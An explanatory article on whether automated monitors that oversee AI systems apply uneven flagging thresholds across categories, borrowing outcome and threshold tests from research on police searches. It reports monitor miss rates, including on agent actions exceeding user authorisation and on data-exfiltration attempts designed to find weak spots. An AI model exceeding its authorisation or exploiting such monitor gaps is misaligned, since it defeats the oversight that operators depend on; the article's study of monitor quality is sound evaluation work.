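# Do automated oversight monitors flag some task categories unfairly or inefficiently?

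## What does it mean for a monitor to flag unfairly or inefficiently?

An automated monitor is a program that checks an AI system's traffic and flags cases that look like violations. A violation is anything the operator wants to catch, such as a request for malware or a command that would wipe a company's database. Developers rely on monitors because no staff could read more than a small fraction of the traffic. One monitor usually covers many categories, including coding and biology questions, prompts in English and in Swahili, and requests from hobbyists and professionals. It may flag far more readily in one category than in another. Users whose harmless work the monitor keeps interrupting can object that it treats them unfairly. The operator may also be paying reviewers to spend time on the wrong flags.

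### From score to flag

Most monitors compute a score for how suspicious a case looks and flag the case if the score falls on the wrong side of a cut-off. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect cyberattack requests among the prompts to Gemini, Google's main language model. A probe is a small classifier that uses internal states the large model has already computed, so it takes very little extra compute to run. A score above the cut-off triggers a safeguard in place of the normal answer. The team also tried using two cut-offs. Requests below the lower one pass, requests above the upper one are flagged, and those in between, fewer than a tenth of the total, go to a full language model for a second check.

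The choice of cut-off depends on how much weight each kind of error is given. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms, giving the most weight to false alarms in traffic unrelated to cybersecurity. A company with other priorities would have chosen a different cut-off from the same scores.

The consequences of a flag differ from system to system. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a monitor that scores a reply while the model is still writing it. An alarm can stop the reply, send it to a stronger checker or call in a person. Classifiers that screen requests to chat models sometimes have a milder option. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers check every request to Claude Fable models. A request flagged for offensive hacking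 normally goes to a weaker Claude model, while one flagged as an attempt to extract the model's reasoning is blocked.

Other monitors watch coding agents, which are models that write and run code for a user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check on the riskier actions of its agent, Claude Code, before they run. A fast filter screens each action, and a slower classifier that reasons step by step reviews the ones the filter flags. When the system blocks an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent tries to find a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and asks for the user's input. In August 2026, Anthropic made this check the default for individual and team subscribers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

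Content moderation works on the same principle. OpenAI's moderation service for developers returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen kinds of content, from harassment to graphic violence. The developer decides whether to filter the content, send it to a reviewer or take action against the account. Large platforms leave few of these decisions to people. Social Media Today reported that TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content in the EU without human review in the second half of 2025.

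### Counting flags and errors

Suppose one monitor screens 100,000 coding sessions and 100,000 biology sessions. Violations occur in 100 of the coding sessions, a base rate of 0.1%, and in 10 of the biology sessions, a base rate of 0.01%. The monitor is equally accurate in both categories. It flags 1% of harmless sessions (its false-alarm rate) and fails to flag 20% of violations (its miss rate).

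| | Coding | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Violations | 100 | 10 |
| Violations flagged (hits) | 80 | 8 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 999 | about 1,000 |
| All flags | 1,079 | about 1,008 |
| Flag rate (flags as a share of all sessions) | 1.08% | 1.01% |
| Hit rate (hits as a share of flags) | 7.4% | 0.8% |

The hit rates differ ninefold although the error rates are identical. To see why, it helps to look at what each rate divides by. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, give the usual formulas. The miss rate is the number of missed violations divided by all violations, here 20/100 in coding. The false-alarm rate is the number of harmless cases flagged divided by all harmless cases, here 999/99,900. Neither figure depends on how common violations are. The hit rate does, because it mixes the two groups. With b for the base rate, m for the miss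 rate and f for the false-alarm rate:

hit rate = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

A flag from this monitor multiplies the odds of a violation by (1 − m)/f, which is 80 in both coding and biology. In coding, that raises the odds from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 12. The odds in biology are ten times lower both before and after a flag. In the example, more than 92% of the coding flags and more than 99% of the biology flags fall on harmless sessions, though a false-alarm rate of 1% is easy to misread as meaning that 99% of flags are right.

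The error rates in the example are roughly realistic. Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4% for its coding monitor on 10,000 real actions, and a miss rate of 17% on real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be 10% or 30%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out, the same monitor missed 5.7%. A miss rate applies only to the test set that produced it. Anthropic gives the same warning about a later figure of 7%, which comes from attacks that an outside firm designed to find the monitor's weak spots.

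Reducing one kind of error also tends to increase the other. Yang and colleagues ran 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 examples of good and bad AI behaviour, and across most of them a lower miss rate came with a higher false-alarm rate. An operator faces the same trade-off when adjusting a single monitor's cut-off.

Hit rates and flag rates vary widely in practice. TikTok said that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions proved correct, according to Social Media Today. A platform can reach a figure like that if violations are common or if it acts automatically only on very high scores. EU law requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission, but a single figure for a whole platform can hide large differences between categories. Flag rates can be very low. OpenAI's monitor of its own staff's coding agents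 raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months over tens of millions of recorded agent runs, IT Brief UK reported, or fewer than one such alert per 10,000 runs. Many of the alerts came from employees who were deliberately testing the system.

### One cut-off, several thresholds

A cut-off is a number on the monitor's own scale, but a user who has just lost access to a model cares how likely the session was to be a violation. The effective threshold in a category is the true probability of a violation at which the monitor starts flagging sessions in that category, whatever their score. The idea comes from research on police searches. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) defines discrimination as a lower threshold of this kind for one racial group than for another.

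The cut-off equals the effective threshold only if the score is calibrated within each category, so that about 30% of cases with a score of 0.3, for example, are violations. The running example shows how easily calibration fails. Suppose a score at the cut-off is ten times as common among violations as among harmless sessions, in both coding and biology. A coding session with that score then has about a 1% probability of being a violation, while a biology session with the same score has about a 0.1% probability, because violations are much rarer in biology. The monitor therefore starts flagging biology sessions at a tenth of the probability it requires for coding sessions, even though the cut-off and error rates are the same for both.

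The usual measure of a monitor's calibration is the expected calibration error. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) defines it by grouping predictions by confidence, then averaging the gaps between each group's average confidence and the share of its predictions that were correct. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) applied this measure to six general-purpose language models on seven safety benchmarks. All six were overconfident, by 13 to 37 percentage points on average, and the size of the error depended on the benchmark. Rescaling each model's scores by a single factor made the error 2.8 to 6 times smaller without changing any decisions. Hu concludes that operators can use this method to obtain cut-offs that can be read as probabilities.

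That conclusion needs two qualifications for categories. A single factor per model corrects the average over all the test items, but it can leave one category overconfident and another underconfident. Also, about half of Hu's test items were harmful, which allows a fair comparison of models but does not resemble real traffic. If a score calibrated on those items gives a case a 50% chance of being harmful, the chance at the coding example's base rate would be about 0.1%, other things equal.

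High accuracy does little to ensure reliable probabilities. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), two of the strongest safety classifiers in the comparison gave less reliable probabilities than a rival. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports that one classifier, which reasons before giving its verdict, puts 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, so an operator has almost no room to adjust the cut-off.

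A cut-off set on one population can also produce more false alarms on another. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) set the cut-off of a detector of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model out of its safeguards) to give 5% false alarms on a curated set of harmless prompts. On prompts from real users, the rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model, because the curated prompts had drawn lower scores than the real ones. Some of the drift would have come from chance, since the cut-off was based on only 200 prompts, but 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the target. Schirmer and colleagues offer a method that guarantees a ceiling on the false-alarm rate, provided that the sample used to set the cut-off comes from the same distribution as the live traffic. The guarantee covers the average over all harmless traffic, so a monitor could meet it while raising many more false alarms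 in one small category than anywhere else.

The quality of the score can also vary by category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports how well the company's moderation model separates violations from other content, on a measure where 1 is perfect. On test data from 2024, the figure is 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment. The measure depends on how common each kind of content was in the test data, which may explain some of the gap. OpenAI also warns developers that rules built on its scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the underlying model, since a fixed cut-off can become stricter or looser after an upgrade.

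### Two complaints

Here, a monitor flags unfairly if the same evidence of wrongdoing leads to a flag in one category but not in another. "Evidence" means the probability of a violation given everything about the case that the monitor could take into account. Suppose a biology student and a programmer each have a session with a 1 in 500 chance of being a violation. With the effective thresholds worked out above, 0.1% in biology and 1% in coding, the monitor flags the student but not the programmer. The operator can truthfully say that both faced the same cut-off, but that cut-off corresponds to a probability of a violation that is ten times lower in biology than in coding.

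A monitor flags inefficiently if the same reviewing effort could prevent more harm. Suppose reviewers skip 1,000 biology sessions just above the cut-off and review 1,000 coding sessions just below it instead. They would miss about one violation and catch about ten others, as long as there are that many sessions so close to the cut-off. If violations in the two fields are equally harmful, the original arrangement was inefficient.

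Violations in different categories may not be equally harmful. Hu scores a monitor by (1 − π)FA + πλMiss, where π is the base rate, FA the false-alarm rate, Miss the miss rate, and λ the number of false alarms that count as much as one miss. Lower scores are better. When harmful content made up 5% of the traffic or less, the best-scoring model was one that missed 54% of it but raised few false alarms. More vigilant models did better when misses were weighted heavily. The same reasoning applies to thresholds. If one biology violation does ten times the damage of a coding violation, the reviewers in the example gain nothing by switching, and the lower threshold in biology is efficient.

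The student's complaint still stands after that calculation, because the monitor flags the student on evidence that it would let pass from a programmer. Whether the greater danger justifies this difference is a moral question that the calculation cannot settle. A monitor can also be inefficient while treating equal evidence equally. This happens when it applies one effective threshold to everybody but the threshold is so low that false alarms overwhelm reviewers.

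Outsiders, and often the operator, do not know the true probabilities. They see the flags and their outcomes, which in the example give a hit rate of 7.4% in coding and 0.8% in biology. The tenfold difference in effective thresholds described above would produce that gap, but equal thresholds could also produce it if coding had more sessions that were almost certain violations, which would raise its hit rate.

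## What do hit rates reveal, and when do they mislead?

Researchers who study police searches are in the same position. They can see whether an officer searched a car and what the search found, but not how likely the officer thought it was that the driver had drugs or a weapon in the car. Economists and statisticians have developed several ways to detect a double standard from such records. The simplest need only flag rates and hit rates like those in the coding and biology table.

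### Comparing search rates

The benchmark test compares how often each group is subject to a decision, such as a police search. If officers search one group of drivers twice as often as another, the test suggests that they require less evidence to search the first group.

But officers who hold everyone to one standard will still search a group more often if its members carry contraband more often. Simoiu and colleagues make the same point about lending. A bank may approve fewer minority applicants because it is biased, or because those applicants are less creditworthy on average. Statisticians call this problem omitted-variable bias, because the comparison leaves out something that affected the decision. Analysts usually try to correct it by comparing similar people. *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2025) gives the example of a lending study that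 adjusts for credit score, income and savings. The correction is complete only if the analyst knows everything relevant that the lender knew.

Adjusting for the wrong things can also hide a real bias. Gaebler and Goel imagine officers who apply a lower bar in neighbourhoods with many minority residents but treat everyone within a neighbourhood alike. An analyst who compares people only within neighbourhoods will find no bias. The same could happen if a monitor applies a lower bar to a topic that Swahili speakers ask about more often than English speakers do. An analyst who compares the two languages only within each topic would find no difference.

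In the running example, the monitor flags 1.08% of coding sessions and 1.01% of biology sessions, even though violations are ten times as common in coding. If it required the same probability of a violation in both fields, it would flag far fewer biology sessions. The benchmark test can therefore miss a double standard when flag rates are similar, and it can also suggest one that does not exist.

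### Becker's outcome test

The economist Gary Becker, in *Nobel Lecture* (1993), argues that studies of discrimination in mortgage lending should test whether banks earn more on loans to minority borrowers than on loans to white borrowers, rather than compare approval rates among applicants with similar incomes and credit histories. A bank that discriminates rejects some minority applicants who would have been slightly profitable, while it accepts white applicants who are no better. The minority borrowers who do get loans are then safer on average, and the bank earns more from them.

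The argument depends on marginal cases, those that only just meet the threshold. If a bank lends to anyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying, its marginal borrowers repay about 90% of the time, whichever group they belong to. If marginal minority borrowers repay 95% of the time, the bank has set a higher threshold for them. The analyst does not need to know what the loan officer knew about each applicant, because repayment rates show how risky the approved loans were.

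The direction is reversed for police searches, because a search is a burden and a loan is a benefit. Suppose officers search anyone with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband, then lower the bar to 5% for one group. The extra searches are all of people with a 5% to 10% chance of carrying contraband, so most find nothing and the group's hit rate drops. A low hit rate therefore suggests a low bar. By this reasoning, the hit rates of 7.4% in coding and 0.8% in biology suggest that the monitor flags biology sessions on less evidence than coding sessions.

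### Infra-marginality

Becker reasoned about marginal borrowers but proposed comparing the profits on all loans. Analysts who use the outcome test generally compare averages too, because records seldom show which cases barely met the threshold. But the average also includes cases far above the threshold, and these can differ between groups for reasons unrelated to the threshold, a problem known as infra-marginality.

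Simoiu and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how hit rates can mislead. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers can easily tell the higher-risk drivers from the lower-risk ones, and they search everyone whose chance is at least 10%. The hit rates are therefore 75% for white drivers and 50% for Black drivers. Under the outcome test, this difference looks like bias against Black drivers, although the officers apply the same threshold to everyone.

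No driver in this example is near the 10% threshold, so the hit rates contain almost no information about where it lies. If officers instead used a threshold of 2% for white drivers and 49% for Black drivers, a large double standard in favour of Black drivers, the records would be the same.

Real risks are spread more smoothly, but hit rates can still differ between groups held to the same standard. In a lending example from Gaebler and Goel, a bank lends to any applicant with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Borrowers in one group repay 71% of the time and those in the other 64%, because more of the first group's applicants are well above that threshold. Some economists have argued that people's reactions to being searched would remove such differences, but critics have found that the key assumption in their model conflicts with the evidence.

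Identifying the marginal cases and comparing only those would help, but the comparison can still mislead if decision-makers have aims besides the outcome the analyst measures. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2023), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, discuss judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. A judge weighs the risk of misconduct against the harms of detention, such as the loss of a job. An unbiased judge will therefore release defendants with jobs at a somewhat higher risk than defendants without them. Suppose that Black and white defendants are equally likely to have jobs but that their risks are distributed differently. One group's marginal cases may then include more people with jobs than the other's, in which case the two groups' marginal defendants will offend at different rates. Canay and colleagues prove that unmeasured considerations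 can make the test misleading in this way even if those considerations are unrelated to race.

Marginal hit rates will also differ, by design, if a monitor's operator sets a lower threshold for more dangerous violations. That operator would do better to compare the average damage prevented per flag than to compare hit rates. In the running example, the hit rates differ ninefold, but the damage prevented per flag is nearly equal if a biology violation does ten times the damage of a coding violation. In that case, 1,000 biology flags prevent about as much damage as 79 coding violations would do, and 1,000 coding flags prevent the damage of 74.

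### The same figures from opposite standards

Simoiu and colleagues show that the two tests can mislead even when they agree. They describe two hypothetical situations, each with a red and a blue group of drivers, that produce identical search records.

| | Red drivers | Blue drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Search rate | 71% | 64% |
| Hit rate | 39% | 44% |
| Search threshold, situation A | 30% | 35% |
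| Search threshold, situation B | 30% | 25% |

Officers search red drivers more often and find contraband on them less often, so both tests suggest that officers set a lower bar for searching red drivers. That is correct in situation A, but in situation B officers set the lower bar for blue drivers.

The difference is in the risk distributions, meaning how the probability of carrying contraband varies among the drivers in each group. In situation A, the spread is much the same in both groups, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. In situation B, the blue drivers' risks are about twice as spread out as the red drivers'. Many blue drivers are clearly low-risk, so officers don't search them even at a threshold of 25%, which keeps the search rate down, while others are clearly high-risk, which raises the hit rate.

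Simoiu and colleagues regard situation B as quite ordinary. Innocent people who expect the police to treat them badly may act as nervously as guilty people, making them hard to tell apart. One group may also be better at hiding contraband. We cannot distinguish the two situations from search rates and hit rates alone, so any conclusion about thresholds also requires an assumption about the risk distributions.

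### The robust outcome test

Gaebler and Goel found an assumption under which agreement between the two tests is enough to infer that groups face different search thresholds. Their robust outcome test compares both search rates and hit rates. If officers search group A more often than group B, and searches of group A succeed less often, the test indicates that group A faces a lower threshold. If one group has both the higher search rate and the higher hit rate, the result is inconclusive.

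The assumption is the monotone likelihood ratio property. Let f_A(r) be the density of group A at risk r (roughly, the share of the group with that risk), and f_B(r) the same for group B. The property holds if the ratio f_A(r)/f_B(r) either rises throughout or falls throughout as r increases. This means that if all drivers were lined up from least to most suspicious, group A's share of the drivers at each point would steadily grow or steadily shrink along the line.

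This makes one group riskier than the other in a strong sense. For any common threshold officers set, the riskier group has at least as large a share of its members above the threshold, and those members have at least as high an average risk as the other group's members above it. The proof uses both facts.

If group A does not face a lower threshold than group B, the robust test cannot conclude that it does. The proof has two cases.

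- Group B is the riskier group. With a common threshold, officers would search group B at least as often as group A. If group A's threshold is in fact higher, they search group A even less. So group A cannot have the higher search rate.
- Group A is the riskier group. With a common threshold, searches of group A would succeed at least as often as searches of group B. If group A's threshold is higher, officers drop the least suspicious people in the group, which can only raise its hit rate. So group A cannot have the lower hit rate.

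In either case, one of the two signs is missing. If both signs are present, group A must face the lower threshold. At least one of the two tests must be right, so an analyst does not need to know which group is riskier.

In *Supporting Information for A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel extend the proof to decision-makers who become gradually more likely to act as the risk rises, instead of applying a sharp threshold. The extended proof also requires, roughly, that these decision-makers be similarly sensitive to risk in both groups.

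The same document explains what goes wrong in situation B. The curves that Simoiu and colleagues used are beta distributions, a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1, and two different beta curves satisfy the condition only if they cross exactly once. The curves in situation A cross once, but those in situation B cross twice, because the blue curve is higher than the red one at both ends and lower in the middle. The guarantee therefore does not apply in situation B. Gaebler and Goel also give a counterexample in which a bank applies a 50% threshold to everyone. It lends to 50% of one group and 38% of the other, with repayment rates of 62% and 67%. The robust test wrongly indicates that the second group faces a higher threshold, because the bank can separate good from bad risks more easily in that group.

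### How well the assumption holds

Gaebler and Goel checked the assumption in four fields: online lending, reoffending by defendants, police searches of pedestrians in New York, and law students' bar exam results. In each field, they divided people into ten bands, from lowest to highest risk, using a statistical model's estimates. They then checked whether the ratio of Black to white people, or of Hispanic to white people, consistently rose or consistently fell across the bands. It did in all four fields, with small departures.

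The New York estimates covered about 1.1 million stops and the lending estimates about 130,000 applicants. The main weakness is that a model's estimate of risk differs from the decision-maker's. An officer sees things that aren't in the database, and these may distinguish guilty from innocent people better in one group than in another. The lending model was also trained only on people who had received loans, since nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

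Gaebler and Goel ran simulations with the estimated risk distributions to find out whether small departures matter. They set thresholds for two groups at every combination of levels, calculated the resulting rates, and applied both the plain and the robust outcome test. When the thresholds were equal, the robust test was almost always inconclusive, as it should be. When it did find a double standard, it nearly always identified the disadvantaged group correctly. The plain test often found a double standard where there was none, and often identified the favoured group as the disadvantaged one.

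In exchange for this reliability, the robust test misses many real double standards, especially when base rates differ widely. A group with a much higher base rate tends to have both the higher search rate and the higher hit rate, even if the thresholds differ moderately. Law school admissions had the largest gaps in base rates of the four fields, and the test missed many of the simulated double standards there. In further simulations with beta distributions, Gaebler and Goel found that inconclusive results became more common as the gap widened.

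They then applied the test to 2.8 million police stops that 56 California agencies made in 2022. In 33 agencies, officers searched Black people more often than white people and found contraband on them less often. In 32 agencies, the same was true of Hispanic people. Nearly all the other comparisons were inconclusive. On the plain outcome test, about a third of the agencies appeared to search white people on less evidence than Black people. Gaebler and Goel see that result as a sign that the plain test is flawed, since a large body of earlier research points the other way.

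These figures are good evidence of a widespread pattern, but they rest on an assumption that nobody could check in the California data. Officers there record many details only when they conduct a search, which makes it hard to estimate the risk of people they did not search. Gaebler and Goel rely instead on the New York data, where the assumption held approximately. The test also covers only the decision to search. If officers are biased in whom they stop, that bias has already affected who is in the comparison.

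### Coding and biology again

For an AI monitor, the test needs only four numbers, which an operator could publish without releasing any conversations. In the running example, coding has a higher flag rate, which suggests a lower threshold for flagging coding, but also a higher hit rate, which suggests a lower threshold for flagging biology. The figures are therefore inconclusive about whether the monitor applies a double standard.

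To estimate how much such a result could hide, suppose the monitor's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless sessions and one for violations, with centres 3.2 standard deviations apart. This reproduces the error rates in the example. The last row of the table shows what would happen if the operator raised the biology cut-off until the effective threshold matched the one in coding.

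| | Effective threshold | Flag rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1% | 1.08% | 7.4% |
| Biology, same cut-off as coding | 0.1% | 1.01% | 0.8% |
| Biology, same effective threshold as coding | 1% | 0.12% | 4.6% |

When the effective thresholds are equal, the monitor flags about 120 biology sessions instead of about 1,008. The hit rate is still much lower in biology than in coding, because more of the flagged coding sessions are far above the threshold. An analyst who looked only at hit rates would wrongly conclude that the monitor applies a lower threshold to biology.

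The robust test avoids that mistake because coding also has the higher flag rate, which makes the result inconclusive. But the test is equally inconclusive with a single cut-off, even though the effective thresholds are then ten times apart. It would detect a double standard only if biology's flag rate rose above 1.08%, which in this model requires thresholds about eleven times apart. An inconclusive result is therefore weak evidence that a monitor treats two categories alike. In Raleigh, North Carolina, for example, police searched Black drivers more often and more successfully than white drivers, but Simoiu and colleagues estimated that Black drivers faced the lower threshold.

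Chance also matters when violations are rare. Even with 100,000 sessions in each category, the gap in flag rates between coding and biology is only about one and a half times its standard error. Another month's traffic could easily reverse the gap, and the robust test would then indicate a lower threshold for biology even though the monitor had not changed. Gaebler and Goel suggest requiring both differences to be statistically significant before drawing a conclusion.

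Hit rates are also only useful if hits are identified correctly. In California, officers either found contraband or did not, and Gaebler and Goel think they probably recorded this accurately in most cases. But deciding whether a biology question was part of an attempt to make a weapon often takes judgement. If reviewers give coders the benefit of the doubt more often than they give it to biologists, the hit rates will reflect the reviewers' standards as well as the monitor's.

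### Why languages are a harder case

The coding and biology example satisfies the monotone ratio condition because the monitor distinguishes violations from harmless sessions equally well in both fields, and only the base rates differ. It is doubtful that the condition holds across languages, since a monitor trained mostly on English text may be much worse at distinguishing violations from harmless sessions in Swahili.

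Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 coding sessions in English and 100,000 in Swahili, with 100 violations in each. The English figures are the same as before. In Swahili the two bell curves are only 2 standard deviations apart, so they overlap much more. The operator sets the cut-offs so that flagging begins at a 1% probability of a violation in both languages. The monitor then flags 1.52% of the Swahili sessions, with a hit rate of 2.8%, compared with 1.08% and 7.4% in English. Swahili has the higher flag rate and the lower hit rate, so the robust test wrongly indicates a lower threshold for Swahili, when the threshold is 1% in both languages.

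The test fails here for the same reason as in situation B. A monitor that separates well gives most sessions a risk close to zero and a few a very high risk, while one that separates badly leaves more sessions in between. The monitor separates Swahili sessions badly, so they make up a small share of sessions at the lowest risks, a larger share in the middle and a small share again at the top, which is the pattern the condition excludes.

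Measuring risk differently does not solve the problem. If risk were defined as the probability that a fluent Swahili speaker would assign after reading the session, the two languages might well have similar risk distributions. But the monitor's chance of flagging a session would then rise more slowly with risk in Swahili than in English. The extended version of the proof would not apply either, because it requires similar sensitivity to risk in both groups.

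The departures from the condition in Gaebler and Goel's four fields did little harm, but those comparisons offer limited reassurance about languages because they involved racial groups whom one model assessed using the same kinds of record. It would be better to measure the difference between groups directly. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), which applies the robust test to peer review, compares how much reviewers' scores vary in each group and estimates how large a difference could change the verdict. The ratio of the variances was between 0.91 and 1.01 in the comparisons it reports, and a verdict could change only at a ratio of 9 or more. That threshold is only a rough guide because, as the paper acknowledges, the index does not follow from the theorem. In the Swahili example, a variance ratio of 2.5, measured on the log odds of a violation, is enough to cause a false verdict.

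Swahili speakers in the example still have grounds for complaint, because the monitor flags about 1.5% of their harmless sessions, compared with 1% in English. Gaebler and Goel note that a difference in how well decision-makers can judge two groups may itself be suspicious, as when American lenders ignored signs of individual creditworthiness to justify refusing loans to racial minorities. But an operator who acted on the test's result would raise the Swahili cut-off, even though the monitor already misses 57 of the 100 Swahili violations. That would reduce false alarms but miss even more violations, whereas improving the monitor's ability to process Swahili could reduce both kinds of error.

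## Can the suspicion threshold itself be estimated?

The robust test fails on the Swahili example because it doesn't account for how much better the monitor works in English. Simoiu and colleagues propose the threshold test, which fits a statistical model to police records to estimate each group's risk distribution and search threshold together.

### How the threshold test works

The model describes every traffic stop in three steps.

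1. An officer from department d stops a driver from group r. Everything the officer notices adds up to a probability p that the driver is carrying contraband. The model draws p from a beta distribution specific to that group and department. The distribution has a mean φ, which is the base rate among stopped drivers, and a second parameter λ, which is larger when risks cluster more tightly around the mean.
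2. The officer searches the driver if p is at least t, the threshold for that group in that department.
3. If there is a search, it finds contraband with probability p.

The analyst never observes p, but does not need to know what each officer saw, because those observations still contribute to the spread of the risk distribution. This includes details that may be missing from the database, such as a driver's nervousness.

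Let I_t(φ, λ) be the share of the beta distribution that lies below t. The model then implies:

search rate = 1 − I_t(φ, λ)

hit rate = φ[1 − I_t(μ, λ + 1)] / [1 − I_t(φ, λ)], where μ = (φλ + 1)/(λ + 1)

The search rate is the area under the risk curve to the right of the threshold, and the hit rate is the average risk of the drivers in that area. If drivers' risks were spread evenly between 0% and 100% and the threshold were 60%, officers would search 40% of drivers and find contraband on 80% of those they searched.

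Each group in each department has three unknowns (φ, λ and t), but the records supply only two figures, a search rate and a hit rate. With four groups and 100 departments, that makes 1,200 unknowns and 800 observations. Simoiu and colleagues make up the shortfall by restricting the risk distributions:

φ_rd = logit⁻¹(φ_r + φ_d) and λ_rd = exp(λ_r + λ_d)

Each parameter now combines a group effect with a department effect. If Black drivers' odds of carrying contraband are 1.5 times white drivers' odds in one department, the ratio must be 1.5 in every department. This restriction reduces the unknowns to 606, of which 400 are thresholds. Departments with different thresholds also cut these related curves at different points, which provides more information about the curves' shape than one department could.

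The model also pools information by assuming that departments' effects and thresholds come from common statewide distributions. If a department stopped very few Asian drivers, this assumption pulls its estimates towards the state average, so a handful of searches cannot produce an extreme result.

The restriction is enough only if there are at least three groups; with three, five departments suffice. With two groups, there are two more unknowns than observations, no matter how many departments are included. Someone comparing only coding and biology across an AI company's products would therefore have to add a third category or rely on prior assumptions.

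### Thresholds in North Carolina

Simoiu and colleagues applied the test to 4.5 million stops that the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina made between 2009 and 2014. They left out the state patrol, which made almost half of all stops in the state but rarely searched anyone.

| Drivers | Stops | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
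| White | 2,227,214 | 3.1% | 32% | 15% (14–16%) |
| Black | 1,810,608 | 5.4% | 29% | 7% (3–10%) |
| Hispanic | 384,186 | 4.1% | 19% | 6% (5–8%) |
| Asian | 67,508 | 1.7% | 26% | 13% (11–16%) |

The hit rates for white and Black drivers differ by only three percentage points, yet the estimated threshold for white drivers is about twice as high. For Asian drivers, the plain outcome test suggests discrimination, because searches of them succeed less often than searches of white drivers. In the threshold test, the risk distributions explain most of that gap, and the estimated thresholds for the two groups are similar.

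The threshold test's results are also more uniform across departments. It found lower thresholds for Black and Hispanic drivers than for white drivers in nearly all 100 departments. The benchmark and outcome tests both indicated discrimination against Black drivers in 57 departments, gave conflicting results in 42, and both indicated discrimination against white drivers in one.

In Raleigh, the outcome test and the threshold test give opposite results. Police there searched 4% of the Black drivers they stopped and 2% of the white drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches. The higher hit rate for Black drivers suggests that police required more evidence before searching them. But the threshold test estimates that police searched Black drivers when the chance of finding contraband was at least 6%, compared with 9% for white drivers. In the fitted model, the share of drivers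 with more than a 20% chance of carrying contraband is about four times as large among Black drivers as among white drivers. These drivers raise the hit rate for Black drivers even though police also search some Black drivers on weaker evidence.

Simoiu and colleagues concede that they cannot be sure which test is right about Raleigh, but give three reasons to prefer their own. First, all the tests indicate that Raleigh's police discriminate against Hispanic drivers, which makes the outcome test's result for Black drivers the anomaly. Second, earlier research on traffic stops makes substantial bias against white drivers unlikely. These two reasons show only that the result is plausible, but the third rests on evidence that the model did not use. Stops of Black drivers in Raleigh were three times as likely to lead to a search prompted by the officer seeing suspected contraband, and 52% of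 such searches succeed. That would produce the group of high-risk cases that the model inferred.

### Checking the model

The fitted model reproduced the North Carolina records closely, with typical errors of 0.1 percentage points for search rates and 2.9 points for hit rates. But a good fit is only weak evidence that the thresholds are right, because in the example of the red and blue drivers, two models with opposite double standards would fit the same records perfectly.

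Other checks are more informative. Real officers do not all apply the same threshold, so Simoiu and colleagues generated artificial records in which the threshold varied randomly from stop to stop. The estimated gap between groups persisted even when the standard deviation was five percentage points. That is a lot of variation, since lowering the threshold for Black drivers by five points everywhere would more than triple their search rate. The gap also appeared in every subset of the real stops when they were divided by year, time of day, or the driver's age or gender. As a placebo test, the team replaced race with the day of the week and then with the season, and the estimated thresholds differed little, as they should.

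The law allows officers to search on weaker evidence in some situations, such as when they fear for their safety or when a driver is on probation. If Black and Hispanic drivers were more often in those situations, their average threshold would be lower even without discrimination. The team repeated the analysis using only searches that required probable cause, a stricter legal standard, and left out searches that a driver's probation may have prompted. The thresholds were then 40% for white drivers, 38% for Asian drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for Black drivers. Black and Hispanic drivers still faced lower thresholds, but the gaps changed so much that the figures are better evidence of which groups face a lower threshold than of how much lower it is.

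Officers may search on less evidence when they suspect cocaine than when they suspect marijuana. If they suspect cocaine more often in one group, the test will produce a lower estimate of the threshold for that group. This alternative explanation was impossible to check because the records do not include the suspected offence.

### A faster version

Every such check means fitting the model again, which can take hours with beta distributions. In *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*, Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) replace beta distributions with discriminant distributions. They assume that signals of suspicion follow one bell curve for people carrying a weapon and another, of equal width, for people who are not. A person's risk is the probability that they are carrying a weapon, given their signal. The coding and biology example in the previous section has the same structure.

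Two parameters describe such a distribution: the base rate φ and the distance δ between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. Let x be the signal at which the risk reaches the threshold, measured from the centre of the harmless curve, and let Q(x) be the share of a standard bell curve above x. Then:

search rate = (1 − φ)Q(x) + φQ(x − δ)

hit rate = φQ(x − δ) / search rate

Computers can evaluate these expressions much faster than the beta versions. When Pierson and colleagues analysed 2.7 million pedestrian stops in New York City, the time to fit the model fell from 5,977 seconds to 42. They ran the test nearly 100 times for the paper, which took less than a day instead of about two months. Police there may frisk someone they suspect of carrying a weapon, and within the same precinct, the estimated thresholds for frisking Black and Hispanic pedestrians were consistently lower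 than for white pedestrians.

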